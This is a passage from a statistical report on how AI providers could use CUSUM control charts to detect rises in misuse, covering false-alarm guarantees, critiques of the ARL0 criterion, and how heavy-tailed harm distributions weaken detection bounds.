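The product of exponent and drift therefore determines detection speed. Cooper and Meyn's results imply that this product cannot exceed the Kullback-Leibler information I, and that the log-likelihood ratio reaches this limit. They also show how far any other score falls short of it.

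Suppose the provider tunes the chart for a rise to 30, but the true mean after the change is 26. The exponent is still 1, because it depends only on the in-control distribution. The drift is 0.54 a day, while the information available is 0.82 a day. For a guaranteed ARL0 of 1,000 days, the formula gives a delay of 12.7 days with this chart and 8.4 days with one tuned for 26.

The shortfall in Cooper and Meyn's formula measures how far the true post-change data are from the data that typically precede a false alarm. With the score in this example, in-control counts that lead to a false alarm tend to look like Poisson counts with a mean of 30. They resemble the rise the chart was designed to detect, so an investigator has to look at something besides the counts, such as the requests themselves, to tell whether the alarm is false.

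Rarer events take longer to detect. Suppose one request in 100,000 is normally harmful, the rate doubles, and the chart scores every request separately. The drift after the change is

0.00002 × ln 2 − 0.00001 = 0.00000386 per request.

The exponential bound guarantees an ARL0 of at least a billion requests if the threshold is set to ln 1,000,000,000, or about 20.7. The delay in detecting a doubling is then about 5.4 million requests. If the provider audits 100,000 requests a day, the delay is about 54 days, and the bound guarantees an average of at least 27 years between false alarms.

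The provider can avoid much of this delay. The bound is on the number of observations, and each request carries so little information that the true ARL0 is hundreds of thousands of times longer than a billion requests. If the provider treats each day's 100,000 requests as one observation, a billion requests is 10,000 observations, so a threshold of ln 10,000, or 9.2, gives the same guarantee and cuts the delay to about 24 days. If the provider instead scores every request but calculates the threshold that makes ARL0 a billion requests, the delay falls to about 18 days.

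### What the mean hides

A chart with an ARL0 of 1,000 days will probably raise a false alarm well before day 1,000. Pollak and Tartakovsky (2007), in *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times*, proved that the in-control run lengths of a class of charts follow a nearly exponential distribution when the threshold is high. Intuitively, the chart keeps returning to low values and starting afresh, so its chance of a false alarm tomorrow hardly depends on how long it has been running. The probability of a false alarm by time t is then approximately

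1 − exp(−t/ARL0).

About 63% of false alarms come before the ARL0, and half come within the first 69% of it. With an ARL0 of 1,000 days, the chance of a false alarm is 3% in the first 30 days and 31% in the first year. If a provider ran a separate chart with that ARL0 for each of 19 kinds of violation, and the charts were independent, the first false alarm would come after about 53 days on average.

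*A Method for Detecting Life-Threatening Signals in Serum Potassium Level* (2016) compares the exponential formula with alarms from a chart monitoring potassium levels in heart attack patients. With an ARL0 of about 180 measurements, the formula predicts a false alarm within 60 measurements for 28% of stable patients, but the chart raised an alarm for 39% of those who survived. With an ARL0 of about 1,203, the formula predicts 5%, but the observed figure was 23%. The authors concluded that survivors' potassium levels also changed. That may be correct, but a wrong in-control distribution would produce the same excess of early alarms, and the alarm counts alone can't show which explanation is right. A provider whose misuse chart raises alarms too often will have the same difficulty.

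People who run such charts may not think in terms of ARL0. *Controlling the EWMA $S^2$ control chart false alarm behavior* (2021) quotes Yashchin's 1985 remark that CUSUM users typically want a high probability, say 99%, of no false alarm within a certain period, such as a work shift. The bound n/e^h can be used to set a threshold that meets this requirement. For a 99% chance of a month without a false alarm, the provider needs e^h = 3,000, or a threshold of about 8.0, which adds only half a day to the delay.

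### When a large ARL0 is misleading

When the data are independent and the threshold is high, the run length before a false alarm is approximately exponential, so its mean, ARL0, describes the distribution well. In 2008 the statistician Yajun Mei argued in *Sequential Analysis* that ARL0 can mislead when in-control data are dependent.

An example in Mei's (2003) doctoral thesis, *Asymptotically Optimal Methods for Sequential Change-Point Detection*, shows how this can happen. Before the change, the observations are normal with variance 1 and share a mean that is chosen at random once, at the start. The mean is 1 with probability 1/3 and −0.5 with probability 2/3. After the change it is 0. The pre-change observations are dependent because each one gives information about which mean was chosen, and so about the others. A provider is in a similar position if a newly launched model has one of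 two possible baseline misuse rates and nobody yet knows which.

Mei simulated several charts 2,500 times each. The table shows two of them, with all figures given as numbers of observations. CUSUM uses the correct model of the mixture, while the other chart tests only for a change from the distribution with mean 1.

| Quantity | CUSUM | Rival chart |
|---|---|---|
| Mean run before a false alarm, if the in-control mean is 1 | 6,402 | 37,815 |
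| Mean run before a false alarm, if the in-control mean is −0.5 | 14,214 | 9.4 |
| ARL0, averaged over both cases | 11,610 | 12,612 |
| Detection delay | at least 51.9 | 17.3 |

By the usual criteria the rival chart is better, since it has a longer ARL0 and a much shorter delay. But two times out of three it raises a false alarm after about nine observations, and its ARL0 is long only because the runs in the remaining third are very long. In the thesis, Mei used the example to refute a conjecture that CUSUM is asymptotically optimal for dependent data. The 2008 article criticized the ARL0 criterion itself, showing that with such mixtures a chart can have an infinite ARL0 and still detect changes after a finite delay.

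This result counts against the criterion more than against CUSUM. The inequality from the proof still applies to CUSUM because it uses the correct conditional distributions. Mei's CUSUM had a threshold of ln 1,000, so its chance of a false alarm within the first ten observations is at most 1%, averaged over the two cases. The rival chart's long ARL0 does not guarantee a similar bound on early false alarms.

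A strange enough rule can make ARL0 misleading even when the observations are independent. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) constructs such a rule, which uses randomness in the observations to choose among several branches. One rare branch runs so long that it accounts for the whole ARL0, while the others raise an alarm after two observations on average. The rule satisfies any ARL0 requirement and detects a real change within two observations on average, though nobody would choose it for a real system.

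### Other ways to limit false alarms

Mei's alternative to ARL0 is the expected false-alarm rate, which Schmid and Knoth (2008) discuss in a reply. It averages the false-alarm rates across the possible in-control cases, whereas ARL0 averages the run lengths. For the figures in the table, the expected rate is about one false alarm per 10,000 observations for CUSUM and one per 14 for the rival chart. The rival chart's frequent false alarms in the second case now dominate its average, as an operator would want.

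Another reply, *Discussion on "Is average run length to false alarm always an informative criterion?"* (2008), agrees with Mei and argues for local limits on false detection. Pergamenchtchikov and Tartakovsky (2015) develop such a criterion in *Asymptotically Optimal Pointwise and Minimax Quickest Change-point Detection for Dependent Data*. They limit the probability of a false alarm within any window of m observations, and in one version they condition that probability on no earlier alarm. They consider ARL0 adequate for independent data but not for dependent data in general, where a large ARL0 doesn't guarantee a small false-alarm probability in every window.

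A limit of this kind guarantees a large ARL0. If the conditional probability of a false alarm is at most α in every window of length m, the chart gets through each successive window without one with probability at least 1 − α, so its mean run length is at least m(1 − α)/α. With 30-day windows and a limit of 3%, the mean is at least 970 days. *An Accurate Method for Determining the Pre-Change Run-Length Distribution* (2013) credits Lai with showing in 1998 that limits on the false-alarm probability within windows are stronger than a limit on ARL0 if the window length is suitable.

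A stricter choice is to limit the probability of any false alarm over the whole period of monitoring. A fixed threshold cannot do this indefinitely. Huang and Veeravalli (2025), in *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability*, point out that because CUSUM's ARL0 is finite, the probability of a false alarm approaches one as the period lengthens. They propose a threshold that rises with time. At observation n it is

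ln(ζ(r) n^r / δ),

where δ is the permitted probability, r is any number above 1, and ζ(r) is the sum 1 + 1/2^r + 1/3^r + …. For independent in-control data, the chance that the CUSUM total is at least b on any given day is no more than e^(−b). With the rising threshold, these chances add up to at most δ, however long the chart runs.

In the running example, with r = 1.1 and a 5% limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm, the threshold reaches 11.8 after one year and 14.4 after ten, compared with the fixed threshold of 6.9. Dividing by the drift gives a delay of about 5.5 days after one year and 6.6 after ten, compared with 3.2 for the fixed threshold. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) develops methods for both criteria without a full model of the data, and also notes that controlling the probability often lengthens the delay. Some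 of this extra delay is unavoidable. Huang and Veeravalli prove that if a detector keeps its false-alarm probability below a fixed limit, the delay it can guarantee with a given probability must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the monitoring period.

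## Are the counts and severities of AI harm heavy-tailed?

CUSUM's exponential bound on false alarms requires a score with a finite exponential moment, which a heavy-tailed score lacks. Whether this matters for AI misuse depends on how many harmful requests come from one source and how much harm one incident does. No published study seems to have fitted a tail to either quantity. Data from related fields suggest that the number of requests per account varies widely but is limited, and that harm measured in money or victims may well be heavy-tailed.

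### What providers have published

Providers report how many accounts they ban, but not how many violations each account committed. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) comes closest to a per-account dataset. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and matches what each account did to a standard catalogue of attack techniques. This gave 13,873 observations, a mean of 16.7 per account, and the median account used 16 different techniques. Because the mean is so close to the median, a few extreme accounts can't be dominating the total.

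However, this measures the variety of an account's techniques and gives little information about how many requests it made. The analysts worked from a summary of each account's activity, so an account that wrote one phishing email could look the same as an account that wrote ten thousand.

Guru and colleagues also graded each account from 0 to 100. An account could get up to 35 points for the threat the actor posed, such as clear intent and technical skill, up to 35 for how much the model could help, and up to 30 for actual or potential impact. The mean score was 46.8. The share of accounts graded medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. This rise suggests that the mix of severities can change a lot within a year, although better detection may explain part of it, and the 832 accounts were only those with enough detail to analyse.

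These scores are capped at 100, so they can't show a heavy tail. The highest-scoring account, which ran an espionage campaign against governments and critical infrastructure, scored 100, only about twice the mean, and would have scored the same if it had compromised ten times as many targets.

The score also adds its three parts, whereas traditional risk formulas multiply them. Guru and colleagues chose addition so that somebody who builds working malware but has no known victim still gets a substantial score. That makes sense for deciding which accounts to investigate, but the score measures how worrying an account is rather than how much harm it did.

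Published case studies are no substitute for complete incident data, because estimating a tail requires every incident above some size. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic cautions that these are its most notable and novel cases rather than typical misuse. Selecting cases partly for novelty will leave out large incidents that were not novel.

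### What incident databases record

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) counted 1,460 incidents in the public AI Incident Database and 9,218 in the OECD's public monitor. The OECD monitor also listed 5,312 hazards, or events that could plausibly lead to an incident.

It isn't always clear what counts as one incident. The OECD's *AI-Driven Cyberattacks Escalate, Lowering Barriers for Hackers* (2026) is a single entry in the monitor, but it covers the whole analysis of 832 banned accounts. Editors could record many attacks as one large event or as many small ones, and their choice would change a fitted tail even though the harm was the same.

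Severity is even harder to record. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) concludes that some uncertainty is unavoidable in incident reporting, including about the extent and severity of harm. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) proposes a dedicated severity field.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker rates the severity of incidents from 0 to 5 on each of ten kinds of harm, such as physical, financial and privacy harm. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) uses these ratings for 1,498 incidents to study how concentrated harm is. *AI Harmonics* (2025) takes a similar approach, counting how often each severity rating occurs. Such work can show that the worst ratings are rare, but not how much worse one top-rated incident was than another.

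### How to test for a heavy tail

The traditional test is to plot the share of incidents larger than x against x, with both axes logarithmic. A Pareto distribution, also called a power law, gives a straight line whose downward slope is the tail index. But other distributions can look straight too. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, drew 100 values each from a power law, a lognormal and a light-tailed exponential distribution, and all three graphs looked roughly straight.

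A simple experiment in *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution*, by Goldstein, Morris and Yen, showed that fitting a line to such a graph can also give a badly wrong slope. In a similar test, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman simulated 10,000 values with a tail index of 1.5. Fitting a line to a histogram gave an index of 0.39, which would wrongly imply an infinite mean. Maximum likelihood, which picks the index that makes the data most probable, gave 1.50.

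For a power law, maximum likelihood leads to the Hill estimator. The analyst chooses a threshold u, takes the n observations above it, and calculates

tail index ≈ n / Σ ln(x/u).

This works because, for a Pareto tail, the average of ln(x/u) is one divided by the tail index. Suppose five incidents exceed a threshold u of $1 million, costing $1.2, $1.5, $2, $4 and $20 million. The logarithms add up to 5.66, so the estimated tail index is 5/5.66, or 0.88.

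Five incidents are far too few for that estimate to be reliable. Its relative standard error is about 1/√n for n extreme incidents, which is 45% with five, 14% with 50 and 5% with 400. With 50 extremes and an estimate of 1.4, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.0 to 1.8. The mean is finite only if the true value is above 1, so this interval barely rules out an infinite mean. If the tail consists of the largest 5% of incidents, a provider needs 1,000 incidents to get 50 extremes.

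Real estimates can be less precise than that. For one set of cyber damages, *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) reports a Hill estimate equivalent to a tail index of 1.04, with a 95% interval from 0.73 to 1.82. Judging by the interval's width, the estimate used only about 21 extremes. A lower threshold would add data, but it might also include ordinary incidents that don't follow the tail's pattern, which would bias the estimate.

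The Hill estimator gives a number for any data, even if the tail is not a power law. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman therefore recommend two checks. The analyst first simulates many datasets from the fitted power law and rejects the power law if 10% or fewer of them fit as badly as the real data. The analyst then compares the likelihood of the real data under the power law and under an alternative such as the lognormal, and tests whether the difference could be due to chance.

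They applied both checks to 24 datasets that people had described as power laws. Seventeen passed the first check, but the second ruled out the lognormal for only one of the 24, the sizes of web downloads, and the power law didn't fit those well either. Most of the datasets have too little data in the tail to tell the two distributions apart. Both are heavy-tailed, so an analyst who only wants to know whether an exponential moment exists doesn't need to choose between them. The choice matters for the mean, which is always finite for a lognormal but may be infinite for a power law.

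### The nearest measured comparisons

Data breaches are some of the best-studied harms that AI misuse can cause, though they have other causes too. *Hype and heavy tails* (Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 2016) analysed ten years of publicly reported US breaches. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (Malavasi, Peters and colleagues, 2021) studied dollar losses, using a commercial database of cyber incidents from 2008 to 2020.

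A single cyber incident can also hit many organisations at once. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to find such events in insurance claims from 2020 to 2024. For physical violence, *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) examined terrorist attacks since 1968.

| Quantity | Sample | Fitted distribution | Tail index |
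|---|---|---|---|
| Records exposed per data breach (Edwards and colleagues) | 2,253 breaches | Lognormal | None, since the tail falls faster than any power law |
| Dollars lost per cyber incident (Malavasi and colleagues) | 3,792 losses | Pareto-type tail | Below 1, typically below 0.5 |
| Victims per multi-victim cyber event (Henderson and colleagues) | More than 150 events | Power law, with lognormal not ruled out | 0.74 |
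| Deaths per fatal terrorist attack (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch) | 9,101 attacks, 547 of them in the tail | Power law from 12 deaths upwards | 1.38 |

Many papers report the exponent of the probability density, which is one more than the tail index. The terrorism paper, for example, gives 2.38.

All four fits are heavy-tailed, but only some have a finite mean incident size. A tail index below 1 means the mean is infinite. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) cites similarly low estimates for cyber losses, between 0.6 and 0.7. It also cites a study of eight lines of banking business, where the index for operational losses ranged from 0.7 to 1.2. Six of the eight estimates were below 1, but only two were significantly so.

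A lognormal can produce estimates like these even though its mean is finite. Edwards and colleagues fitted one to the number of records exposed in malicious breaches. Its median is 3,141 records and the logarithm of the number of records has a standard deviation of about 3.3, so the mean is about 680,000 records, more than 200 times the median.

The Hill estimator would give about 0.73 if applied to the largest 5% of an enormous sample from this lognormal distribution, and about 1.1 if applied to the largest 0.1%. The estimate keeps rising with the threshold because a lognormal tail gets steeper further out. A value below 1 suggests an infinite mean, but a lognormal's mean is finite. The 0.74 that Henderson and colleagues found is therefore weak evidence for an infinite mean.

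The two distributions can assign quite different probabilities to incidents larger than any in the data. In the lognormal model, the largest 5% of malicious breaches start at about 690,000 records. A power law with an index of 0.73 above that threshold makes a breach of 690 million records nearly four times as likely as the lognormal does.

Even if the power law is correct, forecasts of extreme events are very uncertain. The largest event in Henderson and colleagues' claims data was a 2023 attack through the file-transfer software MOVEit. They estimated how often to expect an event 100 times larger. Their average estimate was once every 206 years, with a standard deviation of 621 years across random resamples of the data.

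The terrorism data have the most observations in the tail, but they still don't settle whether it follows a power law. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch rejected the lognormal. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman tested the same 9,101 attacks and found the power law plausible, but could not tell whether it fitted better than the lognormal. Their standard error for the tail index was also larger, at 0.2 instead of 0.06. With either standard error, a tail index near 1.4 implies a finite mean and an infinite variance.

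Large swings from year to year are normal with such data. Edwards and colleagues found no trend in the size or frequency of breaches over the decade. A security company had reported a 493% rise in exposed records in a single year, but one breach in that figure was later revised from 200 million records to 3.1 million, which reduced the rise to 282%. In simulations with no underlying change, a rise of 282% appeared in 17.6% of year-to-year comparisons.

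### Uneven counts are a different matter

Telephone calls may be the closest comparison for requests per account. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman examined the calls that 51 million AT&T customers received in one day. The average was 3.9, but one customer received 375,746, nearly 100,000 times the average. The tail index was about 1.1, but a power law with an exponential cut-off fitted much better than a pure one, so the very largest counts were rarer than they would be under a pure power law.

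A distribution with an exponential cut-off has some finite exponential moments, so it is not formally heavy-tailed, however uneven it looks. The number of requests per AI account may well be distributed similarly. Most people send a few requests a day and a script can send thousands, but rate limits cap the number any account can send.

Edwards and colleagues found that daily counts of data breaches varied far more than a Poisson distribution allows, which is called overdispersion. A negative binomial distribution fitted the counts well, as it would if different groups of attackers caused breaches at different rates. The overdispersion could also arise because companies announce bad news on Fridays or before holidays. The negative binomial isn't heavy-tailed, but clustered counts can still mislead a chart that assumes independent events.

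The number of breaches of at least 500,000 records fitted a Poisson distribution. Large breaches may be independent of one another, or they may be too rare for any clustering to show.

### What carries over to AI misuse

Some of this evidence should apply directly to AI misuse, because people use AI to carry out the same kinds of attack. The number of records stolen from a company's customer database depends on the company's size, whether a person or an AI system wrote the malware. Edwards and colleagues suggest that this is why breach sizes are lognormal, since company sizes are too. Similarly, a flaw in widely used software can expose thousands of organisations whether or not the attacker uses AI.

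Providers monitor misuse, most of which may never cause measurable harm. The model may refuse, the attack may fail, or the provider may ban the account in time. Bans could make the tail lighter if they stop large operations early, but AI agents could make it heavier by letting one person attack many more victims at once. We can't tell from data on earlier attacks which effect is larger.

A tail index for all misuse may also be wrong for any particular kind of misuse. According to *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (2009), the power law for terrorism held within each type of weapon, with different exponents, but not within each region or tactic. Fraud, malware and help with weapons could differ just as much. When an analyst pools several kinds of harm, the one with the heaviest tail eventually dominates the extremes, even if it accounts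 for very few incidents.

Missing data are another concern. Malavasi and colleagues started with 132,126 cyber incidents, but fewer than 3% had the loss and company information they needed. If the unrecorded losses are small, typical losses will look too large, but the Hill estimate above a high threshold may still be accurate. If companies hide large losses, that estimate will be wrong too.

### How the severity scale changes the tail

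Even with perfect data, how heavy-tailed harm is depends on the unit used to measure it. Edwards and colleagues cite a model in which the cost of a data breach grows as the number of records breached to the power of 0.76. If the number of records had a tail index of 1, the cost would have a tail index of 1/0.76, or about 1.3. The mean number of records per breach would then be infinite, but the mean cost in dollars would be finite.

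Taking the logarithm of harm has a stronger effect. The logarithm of a Pareto-distributed loss is exponentially distributed, and the logarithm of a lognormal loss is normally distributed, so both tails become light. A scale from 1 to 5 removes the tail altogether. If level 5 starts at $10 million, a loss of $10 billion also gets a 5, although it is a thousand times larger. Insurance claims have a similar defect, since insurers pay nothing for losses below the deductible and nothing more once losses exceed the policy limit. Henderson and colleagues counted victims partly for this reason.

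Real-world harm is bounded too, since no incident can have more victims than there are people, but a limit that high may be of little practical help. For example, if victim counts follow a power law with an index of 0.74, cut off below one victim and above a billion, half of all incidents have fewer than three victims, while the mean is about 620. Lowering the upper limit to 100 million reduces the mean to about 340. The mean therefore depends heavily on the size of the largest possible incident, which nobody has observed.

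## What happens to the false-alarm guarantee when one incident can be enormous?

To chart severity, a provider can subtract a reference value k from each confirmed incident's severity and add the result to the CUSUM total. The provider sets k above the usual mean severity. This score is proportional to the log-likelihood ratio for a rise in the mean of a normal distribution. If severities were normally distributed, the bound ARL0 ≥ exp(θh) would hold with a positive θ, but it fails when severity is heavy-tailed.

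### Why no exponential bound is possible

A heavy-tailed score has no positive exponent θ, because the in-control mean of exp(θ × score) is infinite. For a Pareto severity with tail index α, calculating that mean involves integrating

e^(θx) / x^(α+1)

over all severities x above the minimum. The exponential eventually outgrows any power of x, however small θ is, so the proof of the bound fails.

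A guarantee can survive the failure of one proof, but this one doesn't. The CUSUM total is never below zero, so a single score of h or more raises an alarm whatever came before it. The chart therefore never waits longer than a Shewhart rule that raises an alarm at the first score of h or more, which means

ARL0 ≤ 1 / P(score ≥ h).

Baron and Malov (2025), in *Practical properties of the CUSUM process*, use the same fact, that the highest total is at least as large as the highest single score, to find thresholds that are certainly too low. If ARL0 grew exponentially with h, the probability of a score above h would have to shrink exponentially, and the score would then have a finite exponential moment. A heavy-tailed score has no such moment, so no exponential bound on ARL0 can hold for it, whatever the exponent.

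### One big jump

The inequality gives only a ceiling on ARL0, but for common heavy-tailed distributions the true value is close to the ceiling once h is high. The argument divides the chart's history into excursions, where an excursion is the stretch from one visit of the total to zero until the next. Søren Asmussen proved in 1998 that, as h grows,

P(an excursion exceeds h) ≈ mean excursion length × P(score > h).

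Foss, Palmowski and Zachary (2005), in *The probability of exceeding a high boundary on a random time interval*, extend this result to more general boundaries and stopping rules. They attribute it to the "principle of one big jump". When the threshold is very high, the total is only likely to cross it by staying near its usual level until one enormous observation carries it over. Every observation in the excursion is another chance for such a jump, so the probability of crossing the threshold is proportional to the excursion's length.

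ARL0 follows in two steps. If each excursion has probability p of reaching the threshold, the chart goes through 1/p excursions on average before an alarm. Multiplying by the mean length of an excursion gives the number of observations, and that length cancels against the one in Asmussen's formula:

ARL0 ≈ mean excursion length / p ≈ 1 / P(score > h).

This is the average run length of a Shewhart rule with limit h. The chart still accumulates evidence, but hardly any of its false alarms now come from accumulation.

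The result requires the scores to have a finite mean and a sufficiently regular tail. The lognormal and any Pareto distribution with a finite mean qualify. In such distributions, when two independent values have a very large sum, one of them usually accounts for nearly all of it. Denisov and Wachtel (2011), in *Martingale approach to subexponential asymptotics for random walks*, give a short proof and compare the result with its light-tailed counterpart, in which the probability that an excursion exceeds h falls in proportion to exp(−θh).

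False alarms from light-tailed and heavy-tailed scores also look different on the chart. *Random Walks and Lévy Processes Conditioned Not to Overshoot* (Foss and Puhalskii, 2007) describes how a sum of light-tailed scores with downward drift typically reaches a high level by climbing in a nearly straight line, through many moderately high scores. For normal scores with mean −0.5 and variance 1, the line rises by 0.5 per observation, so a false alarm at a threshold of 8 typically follows a climb of about 16 observations. With heavy-tailed scores, the chart looks ordinary until the observation that triggers the alarm.

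A related theorem shows what happens if the provider lets the chart run on after an alarm. Zachary (2014), in *A note on Veraverbeke's theorem*, considers a sum of heavy-tailed scores that never resets to zero. If the mean score is −a, the sum is near −an after n observations, by the law of large numbers. To exceed h at the next observation, it needs a jump of about h + an. Adding up the probabilities of such jumps for every n gives approximately

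(1/a) × ∫ₕ^∞ P(score > u) du

as the probability that the sum ever exceeds h. Zachary completes the proof by showing that paths with more than one large jump add a negligible amount. As Baron and Malov explain, the CUSUM total has the same distribution as the highest level such a sum has reached so far. The formula therefore also gives the long-run share of time that an uninterrupted chart spends above its threshold.

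### The same mean and variance, with a different tail

In *Generalized Analysis of a Distributed Energy Efficient Algorithm for Change Detection*, Banerjee and Sharma (2009) calculated ARL0 for normal scores and for Pareto scores with a tail index of 2.1. Both kinds of score have mean −0.5 and variance 1. The last column of the table applies the one-jump formula, 1/P(score > h), to the Pareto scores.

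| Threshold h | ARL0, normal | ARL0, Pareto | One-jump formula, Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 930 | 800 | 850 |
| 6 | 2,551 | 1,100 | 1,177 |
| 7 | 6,950 | 1,455 | 1,560 |
| 8 | 19,020 | 1,880 | 2,000 |

The last column uses a Pareto distribution with an index of 2.1 and a variance of 1. Its smallest value is 0.240 and its mean is 0.458, so k must be 0.958 to make the mean score −0.5. A score above h needs an observation above h + 0.958, which has probability (0.240/(h + 0.958))^2.1. The formula gives an upper limit on ARL0 that is 6% to 7% too high at each threshold, because the total is sometimes already above zero when a large observation arrives.

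If one unit is $1 million, the smallest incident costs $240,000, the median is about $334,000, and the mean is $458,000. With a threshold of $8 million, a single incident costing about $9 million, nearly 20 times the mean, triggers the alarm by itself. When nothing has changed, about one incident in 2,000 is at least that large.

The two charts perform similarly at a threshold of 5, and the Pareto chart does better at 4. At that lower threshold, the one-jump formula gives the Pareto chart an ARL0 of nearly 580, while Siegmund's formula gives the normal chart about 340. Most Pareto observations are small, so they rarely add up to a moderate total. Someone who tested the chart only at low thresholds might conclude that the heavy tail was harmless.

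Each extra unit of threshold multiplies the normal chart's ARL0 by about 2.7. For the Pareto chart, raising the threshold from 7 to 8 multiplies ARL0 by only 1.3, and this factor keeps shrinking as the threshold rises. To match the normal chart's ARL0 of 19,020, the Pareto chart needs a threshold of about 25 or 26.

The higher threshold slows detection. If the mean score rises to +0.5 after the change, the delay is roughly the threshold divided by 0.5, or 16 observations for the normal chart and about 50 for the Pareto chart. In the money example, the provider would need about 50 confirmed incidents to detect that the mean cost per incident had more than tripled, from $458,000 to $1.46 million.

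The gap widens as the provider asks for rarer false alarms. For normal scores, an ARL0 of one million observations requires a threshold of about 12 and gives a delay of about 24 observations. For the Pareto scores, it requires a threshold of about 172 and gives a delay of nearly 350. In general, the delay grows like the logarithm of ARL0 when scores are light-tailed, but like ARL0 to the power 1/α when they are Pareto.

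Banerjee and Sharma simulated a network in which several sensors each run a CUSUM chart and report to a centre that runs another. With ten sensors and all thresholds at 50, the mean detection delay was between 146.8 and 150.5 observations for all four distributions they tried, including a Pareto with an index of 3. The tail therefore hardly affects how fast a chart with a high threshold detects a change, but it matters because it determines how high the threshold has to be.

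In another simulation they optimised a five-sensor network for each distribution under the same limit on false alarms. When the change came after 2,000 observations on average and the probability of a false alarm before it was limited to 1%, the delay was 29 observations for normal data and 36 for Pareto data with an index of 2.1. Lowering the limit to 0.1% increased the delays to 33 and 49. With the same 0.1% limit and a change after 10,000 observations on average, the delays were 41 and 95.

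Heavy-tailed data need not delay detection so much. In *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) note that CUSUM methods designed for normal or similarly light tails often fail on heavy-tailed data. They prove that, for small shifts in the mean, the shortest achievable delay is of the same order for power-law tails as for exponential tails, up to logarithmic factors. Their result requires finite variance and controls the probability of a false alarm rather than ARL0. Much of the extra delay in the Pareto example therefore comes from adding up raw severities.

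### When the normal formula is still good enough

The one-jump formula describes high thresholds, and for some charts the thresholds in practical use are not high enough for it to apply. Denisov and Kugler (2014), in *Heavy traffic and heavy tails for the maximum of a random walk*, locate the changeover for scores with a finite variance. If the scores have variance 1, mean −a and tail index α, exponential behaviour gives way to the single jump at a threshold of about

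(α − 2) ln(1/a) / (2a).

For the Pareto scores in the table, this is 0.07, so the single jump dominates at every threshold shown.

By contrast, for a chart designed for a very small shift in less extreme data, such as one with a mean score of −0.05 and a tail index of 3, the formula puts the changeover at about 30 standard deviations. The formula is a limit for very small drifts, however, and setting the two underlying approximations equal gives a value a little above 50. Below the changeover, many small scores are the main cause of false alarms, and formulas based on the normal distribution may be accurate enough. An operator who later raises the threshold to make false alarms rarer can cross the changeover without noticing, and will then reduce false alarms much less than those formulas predict.

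Neither approximation is a guarantee at a particular threshold. Kugler and Wachtel (2011), in *Upper bounds for the maximum of a random walk with negative drift*, prove bounds that hold at finite thresholds and don't need an exponential moment. They apply an exponential bound to the scores up to a chosen level, then add the probability that any score exceeds that level. Their simplest bound uses the mean score, the mean squared score and the probability of exceeding the chosen level. For the Pareto scores with a threshold of 26, it guarantees an ARL0 of only a few hundred observations, while the one-jump formula gives about 20,000. The analyst also has to know the tail probability, which is hard to estimate from a short record.

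Real harm has an upper limit, but that doesn't help much either. A bounded score has a positive exponent θ, which can be too small to be useful. If no Pareto score in the table could exceed 1,000 standard deviations, θ would be about 0.014. With a threshold of 8, the exponential bound would then guarantee an average of only about 1.1 observations before a false alarm.

### Scoring with the likelihood ratio

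A log-likelihood score keeps the exponential bound even for heavy-tailed data, as long as the in-control distribution is correct. When the process is in control, the score exceeds z with probability at most e^(−z). Large observations are common in heavy-tailed data, so under a correct model they aren't strong evidence of change.

Suppose severities follow a Pareto distribution with smallest value m, and the change lowers the tail index from α0 to α1. The score is then

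score(x) = ln(α1/α0) + (α0 − α1) ln(x/m).

The score depends on the logarithm of severity, which is light-tailed. Banerjee and Sharma pointed this out, believing that others had overlooked it. In their example, the tail index falls from α + 1 to α, and they write that the in-control probability of a score above z falls like e^(−αz). Direct calculation gives e^(−(α+1)z), so the tail is lighter than they stated.

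As a worked example, take a chart designed to detect a fall in the tail index from 2.5 to 1.5. The score is

ln(x/m) − 0.51.

An incident's score averages −0.11 before the change and +0.16 after it. Making an incident ten times as severe adds 2.3 to its score, whether the harm rises from $1 million to $10 million or from $1 billion to $10 billion. With a threshold of ln 1,000, or 6.9, a single incident can still trigger an alarm on its own if it is at least about 1,670 times as severe as the smallest. Before the change, about one incident in 113 million is that severe.

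The guaranteed ARL0 is 1,000 incidents, and the actual value is about 17,700. It is easy to calculate because the amount by which the total overshoots the threshold has the same exponential distribution as ln(x/m). After the change, the chart raises an alarm after about 43 incidents on average. Baron and Malov provide a tighter bound on early false alarms than n/e^h. Over the first n observations, the probability is at most

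(1 + nD) / e^h,

where D measures how far apart the two distributions are, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. Here D is 0.186, so the chance of a false alarm in the first 1,000 incidents is at most 18.7%. The earlier bound would only say that it is at most 100%. The logarithms of these severities are exponentially distributed, like the data in an example that Pollak and Tartakovsky use to illustrate their result on run lengths, so ARL0 also gives a fair picture of how false alarms are spread over time.

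A chart that adds severity minus k would do worse on the same data. The mean severity rises from 1.67m to 3m, so setting k halfway between gives drifts of −0.67m before the change and +0.67m after it. Single incidents limit the ARL0 possible at any given threshold, so an ARL0 of 17,700 requires a threshold of at least 48m. Dividing that threshold by the upward drift gives a delay of more than 70 incidents, before allowing for overshoot.

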